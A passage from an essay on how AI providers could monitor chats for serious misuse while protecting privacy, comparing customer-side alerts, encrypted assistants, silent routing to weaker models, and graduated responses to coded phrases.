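AI companies have begun to build such methods for business customers. Anthropic, for example, plans to let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop weapons. The systems send any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

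OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, which the company was testing with early customers in August. OpenAI learns only what kind of risk its software found and how serious it was. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires companies to report them.

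Both designs let software track how a code develops over many conversations. They suit a bank, whose staff can ask a colleague what "the dentist" means. They reduce the harm to privacy, but they also change who sees a flagged chat. For an employee who calls a job search "the garden", a flag that goes to the employer is worse than one that goes to a stranger at Anthropic. The systems are not designed to detect job searches, but a false alarm could still show that chat to the employer.

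The same arrangement wouldn't work for consumers, because the customer is also the user. If a provider sent alerts only to the account holder, it would be telling a user who planned violence that it had detected the plan.

Encrypted assistants go further in protecting privacy. Confer, which Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike launched in December 2025, runs its model in a sealed part of the server's hardware designed to keep the operator from reading the chats. The model still reads them as plain text, so a provider could in principle run a monitor in the same sealed space and have it release only warnings about the most serious cases. Someone would then have to decide whether to act on a warning they couldn't check.

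A monitor can also act on a risky request without reporting it to anyone. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detected such a request, a less capable model answered it instead. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that this would sometimes happen with harmless requests, and said that the switch would occur in under 5% of sessions overall. That rate would be intolerable for reports to the police, but here a mistake only means the user gets a somewhat weaker answer.

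A provider could treat private codes in the same way and respond more strongly as the evidence grows. If a phrase might stand for suicide, the model could ask the user what it means and whether they are safe, as Carmen's friends did when they saw the lyric. If the guess was wrong, a harmless user would only have been asked one odd question. The provider could hold off on human review until the user's answer or the earlier conversation gave a stronger reason for concern, and report to the police only after a person had read enough to rule out innocent explanations such as a novel, a game or a Monday meeting.
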